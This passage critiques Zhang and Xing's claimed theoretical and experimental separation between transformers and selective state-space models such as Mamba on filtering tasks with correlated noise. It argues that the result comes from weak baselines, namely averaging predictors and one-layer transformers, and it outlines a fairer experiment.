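The second theorem is meant to separate the architectures. The hidden signal follows $z_t=0.9z_{t-1}+\text{noise}$, and the observation noise is strongly correlated from one step to the next. Zhang and Xing prove that predictors which treat this noise as independent have a larger excess error than the Bayes predictor, by a ratio that grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. They count transformers among these predictors.

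The formula that stands for a transformer in the proof is

$$\hat x_{k+1}=\arg\min_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}(y-x_i)^2+\lambda y^2=\frac{1}{k+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_i ,$$

which is a slightly shrunken average of all past observations. An average of this kind is a poor predictor of any changing signal. In this task it tends to zero on long prompts, so its error approaches the full variance of an observation, about 6.3. With a correlation of 0.95, the best possible error is about 1.10. But correlated noise is not the reason for the gap. If the noise were independent from step to step, the average would still have an error of 6.3 and the best predictor an error of about 2.5.

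On the correlated task, multiplying the latest observation by 0.91 gives an error within 0.01% of the optimum, because the signal and the noise fade at nearly the same rate. A transformer has the latest observation in its current token and can pass it to the output through its residual connection, without attention. A transformer is therefore not limited to averaging, the method that the theorem separates from the Bayes predictor.

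The main experiment has a similar limitation. Zhang and Xing compared a one-layer selective SSM with a one-layer linear transformer, each with about 4,000 parameters, on signals with four hidden dimensions. The SSM's error approached that of the Bayes predictor, while the transformer's levelled off above it. The transformer had no softmax and no positional encoding, so its attention could not distinguish recent observations from old ones, a distinction that is essential for tracking a changing signal. Zhang and Xing assert that softmax attention is equally limited to pooling the observations, but they don't prove it.

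A further experiment gave the transformer learned positional embeddings and tested both models on predicting characters generated by a hidden Markov model with 50 hidden states. Mamba kept its accuracy on contexts of more than 200 characters, while the transformer's accuracy peaked and then fell. This is better evidence for Mamba, but the transformer again had only one layer. The number of layers can matter a lot. In Arda and colleagues' results on delayed outputs, two attention layers could pair items from different tokens but one could not. Mamba's convolution pairs neighbouring characters within a single layer.

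Other evidence suggests that softmax transformers can filter. Arda and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers can implement the Kalman filter. Their own experiment with a drifting number is a filtering task whose Bayes predictor is a Kalman filter with constant gain. Mamba-2 was well ahead on this task after 450 updates, but the transformer had learned the right weights after 1,800. This supports a narrower claim than Zhang and Xing's, that Mamba learns to filter more readily.

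Their appendix describes an experiment on correlated noise, with contexts of 8 to 512 observations and a version of the SSM without selection, but the paper reports no results from it. Adding a softmax transformer with several layers and positional encoding would make it a direct test. The experiment should also include a baseline that predicts from the latest observation alone, and the signal and the noise should fade at clearly different rates so that this baseline fails. If the transformer's error still levelled off above the Kalman filter's after long training, the claimed separation would have some support. If the transformer's error matched the filter's, the separation would result from Zhang and Xing's choice of baseline.
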